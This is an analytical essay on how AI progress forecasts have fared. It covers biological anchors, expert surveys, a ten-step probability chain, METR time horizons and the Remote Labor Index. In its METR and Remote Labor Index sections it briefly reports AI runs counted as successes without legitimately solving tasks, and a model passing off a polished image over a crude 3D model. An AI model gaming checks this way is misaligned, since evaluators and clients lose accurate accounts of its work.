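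A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected instead that social pressure had more or less settled a respectable date in advance, and that a higher figure for algorithms would only have led Cotra to change something else. The commenter noted that when she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she attributed the change mainly to further thought and conversation, not to events. Alexander replied that she had hardly any other study to use for algorithms, that the remaining inputs were more or less right, and that the date would still have come out far too late if she had adjusted the rate in the other direction. The commenter answered that her 2022 update listed about five changes that shortened the forecast, none of them simply a faster rate for algorithms, so she had plenty of room to reach an earlier date. Nobody can settle this from the published numbers, but any modeler who makes many judgment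 calls may unknowingly favor those that lead to an unsurprising answer.

### Which criticisms held up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method. He saw no reason to trust the comparisons with biology and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. He thought a model that treats progress as cheaper computation would not account for changes like the invention of the airplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could by 1920. He also argued that if existing methods needed until the 2050s, researchers would look for better ones and probably find them before then.

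Yudkowsky was right that the date was too late, and his argument about better methods is a form of the bypass reply. But progress since 2020 has come mostly from the route Cotra modeled. Larger training runs and better algorithms kept producing gains at a predictable rate, and Alexander sees no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky described. Yudkowsky's supporters can point to the reasoning models that appeared in 2024, which do better by using more computation while they work on an answer, an input Cotra's model didn't track. Whether this counts as a new approach or as another way to use computation is partly a matter of definition, and Alexander thinks its effect is too small to explain much of the error.

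The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model essentially assumed that Moore's law would continue. If chips keep getting cheaper indefinitely, developers will eventually have enough computation for anything, including a rerun of evolution. This objection hasn't mattered much so far, because progress since 2020 has depended more on spending and algorithms than on very cheap chips in the distant future. But Nostalgebraist was right that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers. The blogger also noted in passing that Cotra had based her rate for algorithms on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. An early response, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, also observes that most of her effort went into the computation requirement. Her estimates of it spanned more than twenty powers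 of ten, so it looked like the part that needed the most work.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, defended the report in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. According to Epoch AI's summary, training one gigantic model with 2020 methods is an unusually brute-force way to build transformative AI, so the date forecast for that method is a rough upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. An early arrival wouldn't refute such a limit, but Cotra also published probabilities for particular years, which can be too low.

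Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had two more years of data than Cotra and predicted that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also explained why her probabilities for early dates were so low. She had used single fixed values for the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the fall in chip prices, although she was unsure of both and either could change over time. Suppose a forecaster takes the medium-horizon requirement as given and thinks that growth of 2.5, 3.6 and 10.7 times a year are equally likely. The forecaster's median date is 2041, the same as if they were certain of 3.6, but they give a one-in-three chance of arrival by 2031. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of arrival by the date that forecasters now treat as typical.

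## Expert surveys and a ten-step probability chain

Cotra's forecast was probably too late because she underestimated how fast one input would grow. Other forecasters reached late dates without estimating computation. They asked researchers how far their fields had come, scored occupations one by one, or multiplied the chances of a long series of steps.

### How far researchers thought they had come

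In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson went to a conference on uncertainty in AI, a field he had worked in until 1993. He guessed that the field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability in the past twenty years, without speeding up. A few others with twenty years in the field gave roughly the same answer. Hanson concluded in *AI Progress Estimate* that at that pace human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

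A field that covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years needs another 20/f − 20 years at the same pace. Hanson kept asking his question of experts he met, including these five.

| Field | Expert and year | Distance covered in 20 years | Years still needed at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by analogy | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Representing knowledge | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
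| Understanding language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Grasping objects with robots | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Understanding language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 180 |

He asked them to judge each field as people had defined it twenty years earlier, because it is easy to redefine a field to fit its successes. In some fields, programs had already passed human ability. Two experts told him this had happened long ago for programs that satisfy many constraints at once, as in timetabling.

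The research project AI Impacts later extrapolated about fifteen of these answers in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* and got a median date of 2392 for human-level AI. But when it put a similar question to machine-learning researchers in 2016, their answers implied 2056. Experience explains part of the difference. Answers from researchers with less than ten years in their field implied 2044, while those from the eight with at least twenty years implied 2162.

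Researchers who joined a field at different times can forecast different dates for human-level AI from the same history. Suppose that ability in some field doubles every ten years and is now a tenth of human level, so the field needs another 33 years to reach human level. A researcher who joined 20 years ago has seen ability rise from 2.5% to 10% of human level, which is 7.7% of the distance remaining when she started. By Hanson's method, she expects another 240 years. A colleague who joined five years ago expects 154. Both forecasts are far too pessimistic, because the field covers most of the distance in the last few doublings.

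Hanson asked about acceleration, but that may not be enough to catch this error. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that researchers may not think of steady exponential growth as acceleration. They may also expect a few fast-moving fields to produce human-level AI without waiting for the rest. An error in the other direction is also possible, because some necessary fields may not exist yet, so nobody could report on them.

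Researchers gave much earlier dates when asked directly for a date. In Bostrom and Müller's 2012–2013 survey, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the median expert gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050. That is more than three centuries before the date Hanson's answers imply.

Cardie's answer implied that programs would match people at language around 2093, and Kautz's implied 2196. By 2023 language models could hold conversations, translate and write computer programs. They still make mistakes that people wouldn't, but it's hard to believe that most of the distance to human ability remains. Kautz had noticed progress speeding up in the previous five years, which the simple formula ignores. For robots that grasp objects, the slow forecast looks more reasonable.

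### Scoring occupations

In 2013 Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then picked nine job requirements they thought would be hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. They fitted a statistical model relating these requirements to the 70 labels and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.

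Restaurant cooks scored 96% and waiters 94%. Mathematicians scored 5%, and writers and application software developers 4% each. In 2026 AI writes essays and software and proves new theorems, while people still cook and serve nearly all restaurant meals. The scores cover whole occupations, so AI that does much of a mathematician's work doesn't strictly refute them. Frey and Osborne also gave a loose deadline of perhaps a decade or two, so nobody can say that the overall 47% was too low. But they misjudged which kinds of work would be hard for AI.

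Ege Erdil discusses this mistake in an article for Epoch AI. Frey and Osborne expected machine learning to extend automation beyond routine work, but they also wrote that what computers can do ultimately depends on programmers' ability to write rules for each situation. Modern language models do many tasks whose rules nobody has written down. Economists later made a similar mistake. From 2012 to 2019, most successful AI systems made predictions from labelled examples, and an influential book described AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. Systems that generate text and images soon followed.

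Erdil's simplest evidence is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. It omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. Someone who extrapolated progress on each item in the table would have missed most of what made AI important by 2025.

The same problem affects a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect about 20% of tasks, and automation would pay for itself in 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Each of those tasks would become about 15% cheaper, a 17.6% gain in productivity. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure. If AI learned to do new tasks, so that it could affect 60% of all tasks and automation paid off in 80% of those, the same calculation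 would give 8.4%.

Erdil accepts that trends are often the better guide to tasks that AI can already do at a basic level. For tasks it can't do at all, he prefers to start from the human brain, as Cotra did. Developers have used at most 10³⁰ FLOP so far, and he assumes that finding algorithms as good as the brain's will take between that much and 10⁴⁵ FLOP, with each power of ten equally likely. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the fifteen powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong.

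That calculation is less solid than it looks, because the even spread over fifteen powers of ten mostly reflects ignorance. Erdil himself has argued publicly that transformative AI is decades away, and one can accept his case against extrapolating from present abilities and still expect it to arrive late. But his examples show that a list of what AI can and can't do may leave out both problems and abilities that are about to appear.

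### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has also run large surveys that ask researchers for dates directly. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people in late 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do this for every *occupation*.

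| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2023 put the two milestones 69 years apart, and the gap was also over 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The instructions for both questions were to consider when automation becomes feasible and ignore whether anyone adopts it.

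Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but the two questions differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to estimate automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and finally give a date for all occupations.

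The order may matter for the same reason that unpacking a job often lengthens an estimate. The question about tasks gives respondents a single phrase to consider, while the question about occupations leads them to think of a surgeon and then of something even harder. All occupations are automated only when the slowest one is, so a question that draws attention to the hardest one should produce a later date. For the last occupation to be automated, respondents most often named jobs in computer and mathematical work, followed by jobs in the sciences. By 2026 those were among the fields where AI had advanced most.

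Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may associate "occupations" with physical work, or may answer about adoption despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues made the second mistake in their review for RAND. They describe the survey's estimate for occupations as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question excluded deployment. If forecasting specialists can misread the question, survey respondents probably can too.

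The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone, and the rest gave the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that could do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34. Grace and colleagues weighted the groups equally because nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate. They also had to fit a curve to each person's three answers and combine the curves, and Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgment calls.

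The 2047 and 2116 dates both depend on how the question was asked. The gap between them suggests that a forecaster could move a date by decades by breaking the goal up differently, without learning anything new about AI. It doesn't show whether thinking about individual occupations makes forecasts more accurate.

### What the surveys got wrong by 2026

The 2023 survey also asked about 39 specific tasks, and some of those forecasts can now be compared with events. Respondents expected that AI would not be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, until 2050, 27 years later. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, in the survey behind its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the median was about 2054.

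In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other significant open problems. Todd had been more optimistic than most but had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He writes that most forecasters "expected AI to progress more slowly than it did."

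Mathematics is the most extreme case, so it isn't typical. Computers can check proofs, which gives AI fast and reliable feedback during training. Respondents expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, by 2040, and nothing since suggests that date is far too late. But the same respondents expected it to take even longer for AI to be able to write a high-quality machine-learning paper. Like Frey and Osborne, they seem to have overestimated how hard intellectual work would be for AI compared with manual work.

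Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what happened in the eighteen months up to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting political events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks their predictions for the next six months would have been about right for the next six to eighteen. The forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or total output by October 2026.

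Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Short-term accuracy therefore doesn't settle who is right about the long term, because people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about how much work remains once AI has passed the tests.

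Surveys from 2026 still give late dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the forecasts a panel gave in April and May. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

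Multiplying the two medians gives a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and the probability reaches 50% around 2057, so 2050 is not the date at which experts see even odds. The question also asked what fellow panelists would agree on, which can lag behind what the respondent believes. After critics objected that an earlier report from the same panel had presented answers to this type of question as plain probabilities, the institute corrected the wording, according to an update to *Introducing LEAP*.

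People may be best at breaking down their own jobs. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American workers and the staff of the AI company Anthropic how much of their current work AI would be able to do by 2030. Over half of the staff said at least 80%, compared with 5% of American workers. Anthropic's staff know more about the technology, but they also have commercial reasons for optimism, and many of them do the kind of work that AI is best at. Among people who already use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of other Americans said it cuts the time for some tasks by at least three-quarters. Part of the difference in forecasts may therefore reflect different jobs rather than different expectations about AI.

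### Ten steps to transformative AGI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their 2023 paper for an essay competition run by Open Philanthropy, Cotra's employer. The judges already thought the chance of AGI by 2043 was between 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at a drug company, and Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, argued that the chance was below 1%.

They set a demanding target, which they called *transformative AGI*. By 2043, AI would have to be doing nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at scale and for $25 an hour or less. They listed ten events that would all have to happen. The last column below shows the running product of the probabilities.

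| Step | Chance if the earlier steps succeed | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns new skills faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running the AI costs under $25 per hour of human work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
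| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The five derailment risks together leave a 38% chance of success. The five technical and industrial steps multiply to 1.1%, so they account for most of the pessimism. The third step is by far the least likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient. They expected hardware to improve at most a hundredfold within 15 years. AI would have to make up the rest by needing far less computation than a brain, and they thought it could plausibly need anywhere from 10,000 times less to 10,000 times more.

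Erdil puts the brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the same as Cotra's central estimate. With that figure, the 100,000-fold disadvantage disappears. The most important number in the chain is therefore about as uncertain as the requirement in Cotra's model, although the table lists it as one step among ten.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had thought hard about hidden problems. Their probability for the first step rests partly on tasks that turned out to be harder than experts expected, including driving and OpenWorm, a project to simulate a nematode worm. The worm has only 302 nerve cells, and biologists have mapped all the connections between them. Project leaders had predicted a working simulation by 2014, or 2020 at the latest, but in 2023 the simulated worm still couldn't crawl or eat. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also listed about thirty predictions of when self-driving cars would arrive,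 most already wrong, and wrote that it wasn't obvious that AI drivers would match people on cost and quality even by 2043.

Only three years later, Waymo's expansion makes the doubt about quality look too strong, though the company's costs are still high. It would have been reasonable to distrust driving forecasts in 2016, but the difficulties that delayed the first cars didn't keep growing.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

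In the Arbital entry on the *multiple-stage fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that someone can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a reasonable-sounding probability. This error was behind Nate Silver's low odds for Donald Trump.

Ten steps at 80% each give an overall probability of only 11%. To reach even odds, a forecaster has to give every step 93%, which feels overconfident for ten uncertain events. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave their ten steps probabilities with a geometric mean of 58%. They invited readers to substitute their own numbers, but predicted that few would get an overall probability above 10%.

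Updating on earlier steps matters more than people expect. Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. If AI is easy to build, each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 25% chance. Seen on its own, every step has a 60% chance, and 0.6¹⁰ is 0.6%. But the true probability that all ten succeed is

(0.5 × 0.95¹⁰) + (0.5 × 0.25¹⁰) ≈ 30%.

Each step taken separately has a 60% chance, but each success makes it more likely that AI is easy to build. The second step therefore has an 80% chance given the first, the third has a 90% chance given the first two, and the rest approach 95%. A forecaster who used 60% for all ten steps would underestimate the chance of completing them all by a factor of about fifty.

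Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they had avoided this mistake. For example, they raised the probabilities for chip factories and power stations, because they assumed that a world on the way to transformative AGI would build them much faster than today's world does. They lowered other probabilities because governments would be more likely to regulate a technology that threatened their economies, or go to war over it. That part of the defence is reasonable, since success at one step can make a later one harder.

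It is less convincing for the technical steps. If researchers had found the right algorithms, they would probably also have made progress on getting AI to learn quickly, yet the second step is given only 40%. Running costs and the number of chips needed both depend on how much computation each AI worker uses. If the AI were cheap enough to pass the third step, it would probably need fewer chips too, so 46% for the fifth looks low.

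They answered the objection that progress could bypass a step by saying they had described the steps in general terms that didn't assume any particular design. They did assume electronic chips from expensive factories, and argued for that at length. They also illustrated the danger of overlooking a route by comparing technology to a foggy forest with many paths, where only one clear path is needed to get through.

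Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's demanding target rules out many of the other routes. Under their definition, AI that matched human intelligence, advised governments and wrote respected scientific papers wouldn't count if it were too expensive to run widely. Such AI could still change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, particularly by doing research, and it might not need cheap robots to do so. The 0.4% is therefore an estimate for something much harder to achieve than transformative AI as Karnofsky defined it. They thought their version rather likely by 2100.

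### The ten steps in late 2026

The first two steps have become much more likely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. If the forecast is right, somebody will have found most of the necessary algorithms within five years of the 2023 paper.

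Whether AI can learn quickly is a more open question. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out that people learn many skills over years, getting feedback one attempt at a time. AI can now make thousands of attempts in parallel at problems that a computer can check, such as proofs and programs. Parallel attempts help less with managing a hospital, where the results of a decision may take months to appear.

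Nobody knows what a complete AI worker would cost to run, because none exists. Language models already draft and translate text for far less than $25 per hour of the human work they replace, but long projects that use many copies of a model can cost much more. The calculation about the brain matters less now that developers can measure the cost of systems doing real work.

Cheap and capable robots remain the least developed part of the chain. No robot on sale can do most of the work of a plumber or a nurse, and the experts in Hanson's survey predicted some of the longest waits for robotics.

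The chip and electricity steps look more achievable than they did in 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought companies might refuse to make huge investments without a clear return. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, which superforecasters had not expected even by the end of the year. Spending on computation has risen with those earnings, but the chain requires enough chips to do most of the world's work, and that is still a long way off.

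The risk from regulation remains. Lifland and colleagues' forecast is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down by much, a condition that roughly combines the steps on regulation and on delay caused by AI itself. War, pandemics and depression haven't stopped AI development since 2023. If the risk of all five derailments is spread evenly up to 2043, the chance of avoiding them all has risen from 38% to about 45%. This may be too high, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected regulation and war to become more likely as AGI came closer.

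Someone who now gives the first two steps 95% each, puts the chance of avoiding the derailments at 45%, and leaves the other numbers unchanged gets a total of 1.8%. The total is still low almost entirely because of the estimates for running costs, robots and chip production. If AI researchers better than any human team arrive soon, they could work on all three problems, which makes the original figures of 16%, 60% and 46% hard to defend. Raising each to 80% brings the total to 21%.

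The expert panel's spring 2026 answers imply roughly a 27% chance of AGI by 2043, but the panel's definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a human. Most of the remaining disagreement about the chain concerns how much a very capable AI would help with factories, energy and robots. The ten probabilities can't be used to settle this because each one already depends on an assumption about it.

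## Passing tasks and finishing projects

The researchers in the 2023 survey expected machines to be able to do every task decades before they could do every occupation, perhaps mostly because of how the questions were worded. But some critics of AI forecasts similarly think that a system able to do every part of a job may still be unable to do the whole job. Researchers can now check this, because they have tested the same AI models on separate tasks and on whole projects that clients paid for.

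### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks in software, machine learning and computer security for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. In one of the shortest, the AI had to pick the script out of four file names, which takes a person three seconds. In an eight-hour task, it had to speed up a program that tests financial trades about 30-fold. Software scored every answer.

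Professionals with about five years' experience on average made over 800 attempts at the tasks, which took them 2,529 hours. For each task the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. They used their own estimates for 21 tasks without human times. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

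p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task of length t, h is its 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If GPT-5's 80% horizon is five times shorter, β is 0.86, and the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a 27-minute task and a 25% chance on an eight-hour task.

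A 50% success rate is an average, and an AI can be reliable on some tasks and consistently fail at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster.

### The latest horizons

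Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months, from two seconds to 110 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) summarises a METR report from May 2026, which estimated the horizons of the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and an hour and a half for 80%. METR thought that the companies' unreleased models probably had 50% horizons of 16 hours or more.

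The 12-hour figure is imprecise, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, because METR has few tasks that long. METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but conceded in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that even then few of them were beyond the newest models. Since May, METR has warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. Its reviewers also found that at least 16% of the runs counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours had not solved the task legitimately. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented new METR results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

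The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR hired were unusually fast or slow. At four months per doubling, an error that large equals about five months of progress.

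Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, so some of the growth below 30 minutes may reflect the time-horizon scale rather than better models. But the leading horizon also rose from about two hours to twelve between August 2025 and February 2026, well above that range.

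### Tasks that software can check

METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job. Its task lengths are based on how long the tasks take people who are new to the code. In one experiment on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the programmers who maintained it. The AI models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A two-hour task on METR's scale might therefore take someone who knows the code 7 to 24 minutes.

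Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen.

Most jobs are also less tidy than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messy tasks than on clean ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. If that continues, models will become able to do messy tasks a fairly constant time after clean ones of the same length.

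Developers train models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. This works best on tasks whose results software can check, which are also the easiest for METR to score. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, wrote that he had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025 on programming tasks that are easy to check. He had thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about 185 days in 2024. Models reached an eight-hour horizon about six months after GPT-5.

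Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. METR's November update included some work of that kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

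Other evaluators have found the same contrast. METR (2026) judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, was substantially better than an earlier Claude model at checkable tasks but probably could not fully automate AI research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

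### Skills that no task list names

In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, Newman gives a reason why separate tasks might be a poor guide to whole projects. A programmer who writes one piece of a large program may also come to understand the problem a little better, find a handy way to test that kind of code, or notice something that, together with twenty other hints, later makes her rethink the design. If a different AI wrote each piece and then forgot everything, none of that learning would take place.

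He illustrates this with two projects he helped lead. In 2005 he and two friends built the first version of Google Docs in four months, or about one person-year. They could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they came up. From 2011 he led Scalyr, a company that spent ten years and roughly 100 person-years on a system for finding faults in complex web applications. He could never have kept up by fixing faults one by one, so he had to study a month of them and find one change that would prevent a whole category. When the largest customer left, the company took months to decide that its real advantage was a minor detail of its original plan, and then years to rebuild the system around it.

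Newman thinks he couldn't have led Scalyr in 2005, and that the habits that had worked on a smaller project would often have got in the way. He expects AI to have the same trouble as projects grow. Large projects require people to pick out the few details that matter, keep learning on the job, and notice which of their own methods aren't working.

Suppose a project has 20 steps, an AI gets each step right 95% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The AI will finish 36% of such projects. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, it will finish 90%. Noticing and repairing mistakes isn't one of the 20 steps, so a forecaster who scored the AI on each step would make the same prediction in both cases.

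Newman thinks AI will not have automated software engineering until it can lead projects of 100 person-years, which would take about 16 doublings from a two-hour time horizon. He estimates this would happen around the start of 2035 if each doubling takes seven months, or in the early 2030s if each takes four. He adds that AI might need a few more years after that to become reliable. Starting instead from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 leaves 14 doublings, which would end in late 2030 at four months each.

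The 100-person-year threshold is based mostly on Newman's experience, and it may be too high for AI research. One commenter who researches language models replied that the average project in that field takes three or four months and that even the major ones are easy to split up. If so, AI might speed up its own development long before it could run a company like Scalyr.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

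In January 2026 Cotra, who had joined METR since writing the biological anchors report, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 because growth might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance to a horizon below about 15 hours and a 20% chance to one above about 40.

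Within weeks, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) didn't take the exact figure literally, but noted that the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. She guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She had assumed too slow a growth rate, as in her 2020 forecast, although this time she had years of direct measurements to extrapolate from.

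She also argued that the measure may stop making sense for very long tasks. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A programmer who builds a simple game in a day can divide the work a little, but the parts keep affecting one another. A month-long job is easier to divide, and people often finish it sooner if they write a plan and share out the work. Cotra suspects that many projects of several months are really collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

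If this is right, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size. Some copies would plan and assign the work, others would do it, and all of them would keep records so that none had to remember the whole project. Time horizons, measured by how long a task would take one person, would then grow much faster than before, because a year-long task would be barely harder than a month-long one.

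Cotra doubts that dividing a large project into separate tasks will work completely. People on such projects benefit from an understanding of the whole that their written plans don't capture. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough that workers didn't need that understanding might take two months. But AI can cheaply write far more documentation than any human team would have the patience for, so she thinks the approach could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

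Newman and Cotra therefore disagree mainly about how much of that shared understanding a team can write down. Cotra's best examples are programs AI agents had already written, such as a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. They weren't perfect, but they were better than most people had expected. A compiler has to follow a published standard, so the agents could test each piece against a fixed description of the finished product. Scalyr had no such description, and its managers changed their minds about what they were building halfway through.

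### Whole projects from freelancers

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on complete commissioned projects. The researchers bought finished work from experienced freelancers on the hiring platform Upwork and added some from elsewhere. They kept 240 projects, including animations, floor plans, product designs, data analyses and games. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and all 240 together were worth about $144,000.

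For each project, the AI gets the client's brief and the files the freelancer worked from. Human judges compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. They judge the work as a whole, because early trials showed that a design could meet every item on a checklist and still fall short of professional standards. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

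The best system scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by summer 2026, up from a previous best of about 4%. In November, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra and another Claude model.

The developers of the index also tried replacing the human judges with an AI. They tuned it to match the human verdicts on earlier AI models, but the AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice this. A forecaster who relied on the automatic scores would have put GPT-5.5's pass rate at almost three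 times the rate that human judges found.

### How far projects lag behind tasks

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, slightly longer than the median freelance project takes. If that ability had carried over to the projects, the model would have completed about half of them, but it completed 4%.

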